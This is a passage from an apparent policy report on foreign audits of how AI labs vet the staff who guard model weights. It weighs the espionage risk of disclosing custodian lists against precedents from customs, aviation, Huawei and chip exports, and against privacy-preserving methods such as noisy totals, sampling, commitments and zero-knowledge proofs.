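Recruiters can also find cleared staff without stolen files. In July 2020 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington to acting as an illegal agent of China, and he was later sentenced to fourteen months in prison. He had used a professional networking site to look for Americans with access to sensitive information. He also advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs. According to court documents, about 90% came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. The people he persuaded to write reports for him included a civilian with a high-level clearance who worked on a military aircraft programme and had told him about money troubles.

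Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in Virginia, was in debt when a recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn in February 2017. He later passed secrets to a Chinese intelligence officer. A jury convicted him in 2018, and he was sentenced to twenty years in 2019. Mallory had lost his access to classified information in 2012, so his case also suggests that a list of cleared staff would keep some of its value after the people on it changed jobs. Someone who used to look after a model's weights could no longer copy them, but would remember how the lab protected them.

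Neither case involved an AI lab, but they show that many people with sensitive access make themselves easy to find, which is a reason to doubt that a list would add much. But Yeo mostly reached people who had published a profile or answered an advertisement, and an official list would also include people who had done neither.

### How experts and labs assess human spying

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examined how an adversary might steal a lab's know-how, such as a more efficient way of training a model. It drew on twenty experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether attackers at five levels of capability, from an amateur to a leading state's intelligence service, could carry out each type of attack, and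 whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers combined these judgements into five-point scores, compared attackers' capability with the strength of the defences, and used the gaps to adjust their recommendations.

The resulting catalogue contains 44 types of attack, seven of which involve human intelligence, meaning spying through people. These seven include bribery, extortion, drawing information out of employees in conversation, and placing a trained agent among job applicants. Workshop participants consistently described human intelligence as the highest-priority threat.

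The panel had only twenty people. One of them counted AI research as an area of expertise, while three had expertise in human intelligence attacks. The result also applies more strongly to know-how than to weights, because an employee can explain a training method in conversation, but copying weights requires access to particular machines and a way to get a very large file out. For weights, experts might rank hacking higher. A list of custodians would still be relevant to both weights and know-how, because the people who look after a model are likely to know something about how the lab made it.

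Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the most sensitive knowledge into compartments, so that no single recruited employee can betray all of it. From the third of their five security levels upward, a lab would list by name the people allowed into each compartment, and would refer to compartments by code words whose meanings were themselves sensitive. These lists would be very useful to an auditor checking access, but also to a recruiter, because they would show which few people together knew enough to reproduce a model.

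Labs are spending more to counter this threat. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Anthropic's hiring was growing well before an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October over a hidden recorder.

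Some of the new staff watch colleagues as well as outsiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined.

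The hiring figures measure what labs fear and can afford, not how often spies approach their staff. They also show, in a small way, how much outsiders can see. Revelio builds its data largely from online professional profiles and job advertisements, and these were enough to count the people labs had hired to protect their secrets.

### How much a list improves the odds

Suppose the imaginary lab has 5,000 employees, 60 of whom can access the model weights. A foreign intelligence service that approached one employee at random would have a 1.2% chance (60 divided by 5,000) of picking someone with access. With a list of those 60 people, it would pick one every time, or about 83 times as often.

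A competent service, however, would narrow the field before choosing. It could ignore the lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, and look for people whose public profiles mention training infrastructure or model security. If this left 300 people, including all 60 custodians, a random choice among them would find a custodian 20% of the time, and the list would increase the chance of success fivefold.

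The 300 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The narrowed field would also miss custodians who have no public profile. If 20 of the 60 had left no trace online, the service would find a custodian in 13% of its attempts, and the list would improve its odds seven and a half times. More importantly, the list would expose 20 people the service might otherwise never have considered. A lab that told its custodians to keep their duties off the internet would be safer without an audit, but would lose more by disclosing their names.

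A list also reduces the number of mistakes that could alert the lab. Suppose that one in ten employees approached in error reports it. A service choosing from the whole staff would have about an 11% chance of reaching its first custodian before someone reported an approach. If it chose from the 300 likely people, the chance would be roughly 70%. With the list, it would not need to approach anyone in error, and the lab would depend on the custodians to report.

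Most custodians would refuse to be recruited, even once a service had found them. Full files could make a larger difference at this stage than in finding them. If three of the sixty had serious debts, a service that knew only the names would pick one of those three 5% of the time, whereas a service with the files could identify all three. On these assumptions, the files improve the search for an indebted custodian twentyfold, compared with the fivefold gain from adding names to public profiles. Debt does not make someone a traitor, and the lab would presumably have examined all three closely before clearing them.

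Public profiles therefore weaken the case for keeping names secret more than the case for keeping vetting files secret. A government might reasonably accept giving recruiters a fivefold advantage when an employee already describes her work online. It would have much less reason to reveal her debts or her brother's address, which she told the lab in confidence.

### Why a treaty would give limited protection

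A treaty cannot undo the disclosure of a name or a private file. An auditing state could promise not to recruit anyone on the list, but if it broke that promise, the host state would have trouble proving that the auditing state's officers had found the employee on the list and not on a networking site. Letting inspectors read the list without copying it would not help much, because they could easily remember a few of the sixty names.

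Sharing the list with an ally is less risky than sharing it with a rival, because allies have less reason to steal each other's models and more to lose if they are caught. But allies do sometimes recruit each other's officials. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, received a life sentence in 1987 for spying for Israel. Even an ally that had no plans to recruit anyone could have the list stolen, as the United States had its own vetting files stolen, and the risk of theft would grow with each government that held a copy.

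The host state can make each name on the list less useful to a recruiter. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on weights, so recruiting one custodian might not be enough. Compartments limit what any one person knows, and a lab can rotate its staff so that an old list becomes less accurate. These measures reduce the harm from disclosure, but a list of current custodians would also help an intelligence service look for a second recruit.

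### When the auditing state already has a recruit

The auditing state may already have recruited someone at the lab. Vetting is supposed to catch insiders who work for foreign governments, which might include the one conducting the audit.

Regular access to the list would then help the auditing state protect its agent. If his name stayed on it, the lab presumably still trusted him. If it disappeared, his handlers could tell him to stop work or leave the country before anyone arrested him. Full files would reveal more, such as an early rescreening or an interview in which a colleague mentioned his unexplained income. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001, repeatedly searched the bureau's case database for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. An audit could let a foreign government make a similar check on its agent with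 the lab's permission.

The host state could keep open investigations out of the files it disclosed, and leave a suspect on the list while it watched him. But then an honest auditor could not tell whether a file omitted a spy investigation or evidence of bad vetting. If the agreement required complete files, the host would have to either break it or warn a foreign service that it had found the spy.

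The auditor could also influence the lab's decisions by raising doubts about a particular custodian, which might lead the lab to remove someone honest who had become suspicious of the agent. The inspectors might not know they were doing this, because their government would probably hide the agent's identity from its own arms-control officials. They might sincerely pass on a concern that the intelligence service had given them.

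The same secrecy would distort the auditing state's verdict. If that state had recruited a custodian of the lab's model weights, its intelligence service would have excellent evidence that the lab's vetting had failed, but its inspectors could not report this without exposing the recruit.

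## Cases where one state does check staff screening in another

Governments already check how foreign employers screen their staff, mostly to keep weapons and contraband out of cargo and aircraft. US customs officers have done it at factories in China, and aviation inspectors do it at airports around the world. A foreign audit of staff screening is therefore possible in principle. Whether such an audit could work at an AI lab depends on how thorough these inspections are and on what the screened employees could reveal.

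### Customs checks on foreign suppliers

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) set up the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) in November 2001. Importers, shipping lines and other companies join voluntarily and let CBP check the security of their supply chains, including the foreign factories that fill their containers. In return, CBP examines their cargo less often. The programme had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

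Members must have a written process for screening recruits and periodically checking current staff. CBP's criteria also call for verifying job history and references, and recommend criminal-record checks, as far as local law allows. Deferring to local law avoids most conflicts over privacy and discrimination. A factory in a country that doesn't let private employers see criminal records can skip that check and still pass. But two factories can therefore meet the same criteria with very different vetting.

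According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008), a CBP specialist gives a member company 30 days' notice, discusses possible sites with it, and then spends 4 to 12 hours on a visit, asking questions and looking for evidence that the promised security measures exist. In that time an inspector could read the hiring procedure and ask for proof that managers follow it, but could not reassess everyone with access to the loading dock. CBP thought it impractical to test members' security practices directly. The visits therefore reach the first depth of disclosure, written rules, plus any supporting records the company produces.

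The specialists recorded their answers in software that filled in "no" by default, so GAO could not tell whether they had found a weakness or skipped the question. CBP later carried out GAO's recommendations, but enforcement remained a problem. In 2026 GAO estimated that 480 members had been involved in about 2,200 security incidents over five years, roughly 1% of all incidents in the cargo supply chain. An incident does not prove that a member screened its staff badly, since smugglers can use an honest company's containers. But one member stayed in the programme after an incident in 2021 and was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. In several cases CBP did not explain why it had taken no action. An auditing state that found careless vetting at an AI lab would gain little unless the agreement specified what happened next.

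### Joint visits in China

For years China was the only country that refused to let CBP's inspectors in. US companies that bought mainly from Chinese suppliers could join C-TPAT but could not reach its higher tiers, which bring the largest reductions in cargo inspections.

In 2006 Congress told CBP to test whether private firms could make the visits instead. CBP approved 11 firms and drew up a list of 304 importers that bought at least three-quarters of their imports from China. GAO reported that by mid-December 2007, 14 importers had shown interest and only one had gone through a validation. Importers had to pay for the visit, and they worried about revealing business secrets to another company. CBP also kept the final decision on each importer's status, so the fee did not guarantee a better tier.

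China's customs minister, Mu Xinsheng, then agreed instead to joint visits in which CBP's specialists would accompany Chinese officials, according to Kulisch's trade-press article *China to host C-TPAT meeting*. The first round probably took place in March 2008. FreightWaves' *Second round of C-TPAT reviews in China* dated it to the March before the second round, which was in November 2008. A later article put it in 2007, but according to GAO, China was still refusing access then.

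The second round covered suppliers of 15 C-TPAT members, and the third, which ended in February 2010, covered suppliers of 22 more. Kulisch, in *China, U.S. inch forward*, gave a total of 40 importers for all three rounds, which leaves about three for the first. More than 400 companies with most of their import operations in China were still stuck in the lowest tier. The two customs services signed a memorandum in May 2010 that allowed talks on further visits, but China had still not opened fully to CBP. Intertek, which sells security checks to exporters, later advertised that China had agreed to 100 audits in 2011, with another 100 expected in 2012.

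China gained easier access to the US market for its exporters, and CBP gave Chinese customs officials technical help with assessing trusted traders. China also kept control of the visits. A Chinese official could hear every question a US inspector asked, so a factory manager would have had good reason not to volunteer problems. The same arrangement at an AI lab would reassure the host state that foreign inspectors were not approaching its engineers privately, but it would make candid interviews unlikely.

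CBP and its allies have moved further, towards accepting each other's results. Under a mutual recognition arrangement, CBP relies on a foreign customs service to check companies in that service's country. The two sides first compare their programmes, plan how recognition would work and run a pilot, as GAO described in August 2008. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2013), CBP accepted 26 foreign validations in 2009 and 285 in 2012. Officials of one partner said differences in privacy law made it harder to share information, even though the programme deals mainly with companies. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) lists the 11 partners with which CBP had arrangements by late 2016, and China is not among them.

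Access to China can also shrink, as it has under a related programme. The Container Security Initiative posts US customs officers at foreign ports to help choose which containers to examine before they sail. HSToday, relaying a later GAO review, reported that the officers had left the port of Shanghai in April 2021 and had also left Shenzhen.

### Background checks at foreign airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) assesses security at foreign airports that have direct flights to the United States or that US airlines serve. It uses standards set by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). These require governments to ensure that people pass a background check before entering an airport's restricted areas unescorted, and that checks are repeated at intervals. A check covers identity and previous experience, including criminal history where national law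 allows.

Airport staff can defeat most other precautions. In February 2016 a bomb hidden in a laptop exploded on a flight from Mogadishu. Security-camera footage appeared to show airport workers handing the laptop to the passenger after he had gone through screening, too late for the checkpoint's X-ray machines to detect it.

TSA's inspectors observe airport operations, interview officials and review documents. For background checks, they can ask who runs them, what they cover and what happens when someone fails. They may also look at records in the office that issues passes, but the published accounts don't show how often they do so or whether the records include names. TSA treats the detailed results as sensitive, according to Defense Daily, so GAO leaves them out of its public reports.

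The summaries GAO publishes show mixed results. GAO reviewed assessments from fiscal year 2006 to May 2011 and found that some airports met every standard while others had serious failings, commonly in controlling access. It also noted that TSA had trouble getting into some foreign airports. But GAO later reported that TSA had excellent access in Europe, which TSA officials credited to their close relationship with the European Commission. TSA and the Commission carry out some assessments together.

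Airports have a strong reason to let the inspectors in. If an airport's security is inadequate and its government doesn't correct the problem, US law allows the United States to warn passengers publicly and to restrict or stop flights. In 1993 the United States suspended direct flights to and from Lagos because of poor airport security. The law applies to airports in Shanghai as well as London, because it makes no exception for rivals.

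ICAO has run security audits since 2002, covering all its member states, including the United States and China. Governments nominate experts as auditors, and ICAO trains them. The auditors mainly check whether a government has adequate security rules and enforces them, and they visit airports to see the rules in practice. The audited state receives the full findings, which remain confidential, while other members see summary results and warnings about serious unresolved problems.

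ICAO's audits are the best evidence that rival states can accept common rules on vetting staff and let outsiders check them. But common rules tend to suit the least demanding members. Defense Daily quoted John Katko, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, as saying that some foreign airports were meeting ICAO's standards, and he wanted the US government to get those standards raised. Two rival states could probably agree that every AI lab must vet the people who handle weights, but they could then spend years arguing about what the vetting should include.

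### British-cleared staff at a Huawei company

In 2010 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff searched Huawei's products for security flaws that could endanger British phone and internet networks. They worked for a Huawei-owned company, but the British government vetted them. They needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that British intelligence officers hold, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it.

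A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a leading part in choosing its senior managers. In 2014 it also set up an oversight board, with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, including its handling of personnel. The board repeatedly concluded that the centre was independent enough to do its work.

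The board was much less satisfied with Huawei. From 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks from the company's equipment, because Huawei developed its software so poorly. Britain's cyber security agency did not attribute the flaws to interference by the Chinese state. For years the centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it examined matched the software running in British networks. An auditor of vetting could have a similar problem, because a lab might show it sixty flawless files without proving that those people were the only ones who could access the lab's model weights.

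Britain let Huawei sell to its network operators in return for opening its code. But in July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It acted mainly because new US sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make its products harder to assess. The inspection arrangement thus lost much of its value because of a third country's decision.

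The Huawei centre involved deeper vetting than C-TPAT or the airport assessments, but the people vetted were the inspectors. British officials saw the full files of the inspectors in Banbury because they were applying for British clearances. The officials did not inspect how Huawei screened the engineers in Shenzhen who wrote the code. A comparable arrangement at an American lab would let China choose and clear people to examine the lab's work, but would not let it see the lab's own vetting files.

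The Huawei centre weakens one part of the argument about recruitment lists. Huawei employed the centre's staff, so it knew the names of a few dozen people with high-level British security clearance who studied weaknesses in British networks. Chinese intelligence could have obtained those names from the company. Britain accepted the risk because it wanted to see Huawei's code. However, those people mostly handled Huawei's secrets, which China had no need to steal.

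### Conditions on exports of AI chips

Data centres that run advanced US chips resemble AI labs more closely than factories or airports do. Their technicians have physical access to the machines that hold model weights, and a dishonest one might let unauthorised people use the chips. The United States requires licences for many exports of these chips, which lets the Commerce Department set security conditions for the data centres that receive them.

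In October 2024 the department began letting foreign data centres apply for advance approval to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security and accept visits by US officials. A broader rule issued in January 2025 would have set detailed security standards for data centres in much of the world, but in May the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

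The clearest known condition on staff applied to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2024 Axios reported that the US government had licensed chips for the site, which Microsoft ran as part of a partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company. The licence required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. As with the June 2026 order to Anthropic, an access log that recorded nationalities and employers would be enough to check compliance, but it could not show whether an Emirati technician was in debt to a Chinese recruiter.

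In November 2025 the department authorised larger exports, allowing G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The sales were subject to what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish in full. In January 2026 it made sales of Nvidia's less advanced H200 to China eligible for case-by-case licences, with conditions that included adequate security procedures at the buyer.

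US law generally keeps the contents of export licences confidential, so outside observers can't tell whether the obligations on staff now in force in the Gulf are stricter than the reported ones or little more than a ban on certain nationalities. The secrecy also makes these licences less useful as a model for an agreement between states, since China could not copy terms it had never seen.

US officials have used export controls to get inspectors into China. They visit Chinese companies to check that controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be, and the Chinese commerce ministry has to agree to each visit. After long delays to these visits, the Commerce Department announced in October 2022 that it would restrict trade with companies it could not check within 60 days because their government prevented the check. China soon allowed more visits, and that December the department took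 25 Chinese organisations off a list of buyers it had been unable to verify. The visits mostly concern equipment and its use, and are not meant to check staff vetting.

### How closely these cases resemble an AI lab

| Case | What the inspected side gets | What inspectors see about staff | What the staff could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TPAT | Fewer cargo inspections | Hiring procedures and supporting records | How to tamper with a shipment |
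| Foreign airports | Direct flights to the United States | Screening rules and possibly pass records | Ways around airport security |
| Huawei centre | Sales to British networks | Full files, but only on the centre's British-cleared staff | Huawei's code and flaws in British networks |
| AI chips in the Gulf | Advanced US chips | Nationality and employer limits in one reported licence | Access to US chips and any weights stored there |

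Inspecting states mostly had no reason to recruit the people they asked about. The United States has no use for what a baggage handler in Shanghai knows about getting a bomb onto a plane to Los Angeles. If OpenAI stores a model's weights in Abu Dhabi, US officials who ask about the technicians there are protecting an American company's property. Similarly, NATO and EU inspectors check how members protect secrets that are already shared. But a state auditing a foreign AI lab might badly want the weights that the vetted employees guard, which would give it a reason to recruit them.

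These cases support a modest audit, in which foreign inspectors read a lab's rules, visit its offices with host-state officials, and ask for evidence that managers carry out the required checks. The lab could black out the names in that evidence. The audit would be more intrusive than a C-TPAT visit, but it would reveal far less about staff than British officials knew about those in Banbury. None of these cases is a good precedent for giving a rival the names or full files of people who guard the host state's own secrets.

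The inspecting side could also withhold trade, which was much of the reason its inspectors were let in. A factory owner who turned away US inspectors risked losing an American customer, and an airport could lose its flights. An American lab has less to lose by refusing a Chinese inspector, unless its government has promised access in return for limits on Chinese labs. The United States could make chip sales to China depend on audits of Chinese labs, but China would want something similar in return, and the customs programmes have involved little reciprocal inspection. The United States offered the 33 countries in the Container Security Initiative the chance to post their own officers at American ports, but GAO found that only Canada and Japan had done so by July 2008. European officials thought that posting large numbers of inspectors at each other's ports would waste staff.

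That objection is weaker for AI labs, because there are few of them and few people at each have access to the model weights. CBP had more than 400 companies in China waiting for visits. An inspector who spent an hour on each of sixty vetting files would finish in eight working days, if the host state allowed access to the files.

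## Auditing with totals, samples and cryptographic proofs instead of names

A host state that refuses to show foreign inspectors sixty vetting files might still let them see figures about the files, read some of the files with the names removed, or check a mathematical proof about them. These methods reveal less to a recruiter than a list of names would, but they leave a dishonest lab more room to cheat.

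### Totals

Each quarter, the lab could report how many people it had vetted, refused, rescreened on time and removed from sensitive posts. The auditing state could use a dozen such numbers to spot a growing backlog of rescreenings, or to ask why a lab that had vetted 300 people had refused none.

The US government publishes similar figures about security clearances, and they are easy to misread. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937 people eligible to see classified information, 4.2% more than a year earlier. Approvals rose by 44% over the same period. Officials had been working through a backlog, and some databases could not separate first clearances from renewals, so the rise does not by itself show that standards were relaxed. In the released copy, the government blacked out the share of intelligence-agency decisions that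 ended in refusal or revocation, which is probably the figure an auditor would most want.

Governments can be wary of disclosing even harmless-looking breakdowns. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that officials had stopped publishing how many clearances belonged to contractors and to government employees, among other details. A spokesman said they had removed information that "might be of value to our adversaries". The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, doubted this explanation in *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*, since the same figures for earlier years were still public.

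Totals can also be wrong without anyone lying. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the US clearance data auditors reviewed from fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. A lab with sixty custodians has far less to keep track of, but a foreign auditor who found an error in its figures could not easily tell whether it was accidental or deliberate.

A dishonest lab could invent its totals, or count people it had barely checked. US Investigations Services, once the US government's main provider of background investigations, faced a lawsuit accusing it of submitting thousands of checks that were incomplete or not properly reviewed. According to the Project On Government Oversight, the company and its parent settled for $30 million in 2015 without admitting fault. If the accusation was true, a tally of submitted reports would have included those checks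 as finished.

### How two totals can expose one person

Suppose the lab reports 60 weight custodians at the end of March and 59 at the end of June. If only one engineer left the company that spring and nobody changed posts, a foreign intelligence service can infer that she was a custodian and may still be worth recruiting.

*Differential Privacy*, a 2018 primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, gives a similar example. One professor writes that 202 of a university's 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000 a year. A month later, another professor gives the figures as 201 of 3,004. A classmate who knows that John dropped out in between can work out that his family earns over $350,000, although neither professor named him.

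The lab could report less often or round its figures, but this would only make subtraction harder, not prevent it. For example, if the lab rounded to the nearest ten, a fall from 55 custodians to 54 would change the published figure from 60 to 50, and one departure would again be visible.

### The cost of hiding individuals with noise

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published figure can depend on any one person. To keep within the limit, an organisation adds random noise to the true figure. In the university example, the professors might receive counts of 204 and 199 instead of 202 and 201, and the classmate could no longer tell whether John had affected the true count.

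The formal definition compares two versions of the lab's records that differ in one person's entry. For any set of possible reports, the probability that one version produces a report in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that the other does. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) controls how strict the limit is. At ε = 0, the records would have no effect on the probability of any report, so the report would be useless. At ε = 0.5, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

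This limit also restricts what an auditor can find out. Suppose the lab publishes a noisy count of custodians who lack valid vetting, and the auditor raises an alarm if the count is too high. Let α be the probability of a false alarm when everyone is vetted, and p the probability of an alarm when exactly one person is not. The two situations differ in one person's entry, so the definition implies that

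p ≤ e^ε × α

With ε = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability p of catching the unvetted person is at most 1.65 × 5%, or about 8%. An auditor who ignored the report and raised the alarm at random one time in twenty would catch that person 5% of the time, so the report barely helps. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain that the bound applies to every possible test, so a cleverer auditor could not exceed it. They consider an attacker trying to learn something about one person, but the same mathematics applies to an inspector looking for one violation.

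The lab could weaken the privacy guarantee to make the audit more useful. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), a paper on business statistics, rearranges the same inequality to show that ε must be at least the natural logarithm of p/α, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. To catch one unvetted custodian 80% of the time with 5% false alarms, the auditor would need an ε of at least ln 16, or about 2.8. At that setting, the guarantee would also allow a recruiter's test about one person to succeed up to 80% of the time with the same false-alarm rate. Repeated reports weaken privacy further because their ε values add up. Four quarterly reports at 0.5 each would total 2 within a year.

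Noisy totals are better at revealing widespread failures than isolated ones. If the lab added Laplace noise, the standard type for counts, with ε = 0.5, an auditor who accepted 5% false alarms would detect five unvetted custodians about 59% of the time and ten about 97% of the time. But unless the auditor helped generate the noise, a dishonest lab could keep redrawing it until the published count looked good.

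Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, describe finding unusual records and protecting privacy as "intrinsically conflicting tasks". They settle for reporting counts of unusual records, with random noise added, instead of identifying them. The US Census Bureau had an easier task when it used differential privacy for the 2020 census, because people using the data mostly wanted facts about places rather than individual residents.

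An agreement could avoid much of this conflict by having the lab add noise to the number of custodians but report the exact number of violations. The lab mainly needs to hide who the custodians are, and a recruiter learns little from being told that none of them lacks valid vetting. The 8% limit would no longer apply to violations, though a report of exactly one might let colleagues guess whom it concerned. The auditor would still have only the lab's word that the number was true.

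### Samples of files

An auditor who reads a random sample of the files, with the names removed, does not have to rely entirely on the lab's own counts. The auditor can see whether the interviews took place and whether the adjudicator dealt with the problems that came up in them.

If there are N files, D of them are defective and the auditor reads n, the probability of drawing at least one defective file is

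1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n files from N, and C(N−D, n) is the number of ways to choose n that are all sound. The fraction is therefore the probability of missing every defective file. Suppose the lab has 400 files on staff at its more sensitive levels and the auditor draws 60. The auditor has a 73% chance of drawing at least one defective file if eight are defective, but only a 15% chance if one is. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to read 124 files in the first case and 380 in the second.

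Sampling saves even less work when the group is small. If one of the sixty custodians' files is defective, the auditor would have to read 57 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests have the same problem. According to guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), sampling can show that an infestation is below a given level but can never prove that a pest is absent.

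Nuclear inspectors also rely on sampling. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges its checks mainly by the probability of finding at least one defective item. It usually assumes that someone has diverted one "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb. A thief could take a lot from a few containers, leaving large defects that are easy to notice, or a little from many, giving inspectors many chances to find a small one. Auditors of an AI lab may have neither advantage, because an intelligence service needs only one recruit there, and the recruit's file may look perfect.

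The sampling formula gives the chance of drawing at least one defective file, but the auditor must also recognise the defect. If the auditor noticed only half the defects in the files they read, the chance of finding at least one of the eight would fall from 73% to about 47%. A trained agent with a real degree, no debts and convincing referees might have a file with no defects, in which case even reading all 400 files would not expose him.

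A dishonest lab could also forge files. If it knew a few days ahead which sixty files the auditor would read, it could write up interviews that never happened. It could also leave someone off the list of files so that the auditor could not select that person's file. Comparing the list with access logs might reveal the omission, if the logs were genuine.

Removing names does not fully protect staff, because other details can identify them. Nissim and colleagues describe how Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees in the 1990s without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the public voter register, found that only one hospital record matched the governor's sex, date of birth and postcode, and sent him his medical records. An AI engineer's degrees, employers and dates of employment might also match only one profile on a networking site. The lab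 could remove these details too, but then the auditor could not check whether the lab had verified them. An auditor who drew a new random sample of sixty of the 400 files each year would read more than half of them within five years.

### Fixing the records before the auditor chooses

Cryptography can stop a lab from secretly changing a file after the auditor has asked for it. The lab first runs every file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a document into a short string of characters. Changing one word of the document gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same string under a sound modern function. The lab then gives the auditor the strings, which commits it to the files without showing them. When the auditor later receives a file, they can run the same calculation and check whether the strings match.

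The lab has to add a long random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, a recruiter who suspected that an entry contained only an engineer's name and "level 5" could hash those words and look for a match.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes such a scheme for North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete declaration of the sites, but North Korea did not want to hand over a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would divide the map into 151,200 grid points and record what is at each one, even if the entry is "nothing". It would hash the entries, combine the hashes in pairs and hash those, and continue until a single string represented the whole map. Its diplomats could give that string to the Americans at the start of talks. Later, North Korea could reveal sites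 one at a time and prove that each had been in the original declaration, without revealing the others.

An AI lab could use the same structure with an entry for every employee number, most of them reading "no access to weights". If inspectors saw someone with pass 2,417 enter a protected room, they could demand to see only that entry. A commitment proves only that the lab has not changed its declaration, and a lab could just as easily commit to 400 forged files. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to check whether the declaration was true and complete.

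### Proving that every pass belongs to a vetted person

A lab can go further and prove a statement about its whole list of custodians without opening any entry. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, which *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) defines as a way to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

In a simple example, an engineer's pass contains a secret number x. The lab publishes y = g^x, using arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. To prove that it contains x, the pass picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The auditor's computer replies with a random number c, and the pass answers with s = r + cx. The computer then checks that g^s = t × y^c, which is true if the pass used x, because g^(r+cx) equals g^r × (g^x)^c. A fake pass could succeed only by guessing c in advance. The auditor learns nothing about x, because it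 is hidden by a new r each time.

More elaborate proofs can cover many conditions at once, and the lab can send them as a single message without any exchange. An audit could work like this:

1. Whoever grants access issues each approved person a digital credential containing a secret number, a sensitivity level and the date of the next rescreening. The issuer signs it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.
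2. The lab lists every pass that opens a room where it keeps model weights, and gives the auditor a commitment to the list.
3. Each quarter, the lab produces a proof that every pass on the list has its own credential, that the issuer signed it for level 5 and has not withdrawn it, and that no rescreening is overdue.
4. The auditor runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment and the issuer's public key, and either accepts or rejects it.

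The auditor sees no names. If the lab pads its list with blank entries, the auditor doesn't see the number of custodians either, so a recruiter can't subtract one quarter's figure from the next. Unlike a noisy total, the proof also reveals a single violation, because the lab can't produce a valid proof if even one custodian's rescreening is a day late. Labs would probably want some tolerance, so the statement could allow, for example, up to two rescreenings that are less than a month overdue.

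A dishonest lab could keep a pass off the list or let someone in with an ordinary key, so the auditor would need to inspect the locks and confirm that they open only for listed passes. Even then, the proof would cover only the doors. An engineer who can reach the weights through a network account doesn't need to go through a door, so the accounts would need the same checks.

Employees could also lend each other their passes. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020), a paper on digital identity, concludes that discouraging people from sharing anonymous credentials seems to require some way of linking one use to another. At an AI lab, such links would let an auditor with the door records follow an unnamed person's movements. After a few months, a pattern of night shifts and holidays might identify that person.

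The most serious weakness is that the proof depends on a trustworthy issuer. A valid proof shows that someone with the right key approved every custodian, but not that the approval followed a careful investigation. Herman Simm, the Russian agent who ran Estonia's clearance office, could have issued valid credentials for years, including one to himself. A host state that controlled the key could sign a credential for one of its own intelligence officers without invalidating the proof. The auditing state would therefore need a reason to trust the issuer, and the issuer might have to be someone other than the lab or its government.

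### What already exists

No lab or government is publicly known to use such a system to prove to another state how it vets staff. The zero-knowledge research on AI that Baker and colleagues cite is about computations, not the people who run them.

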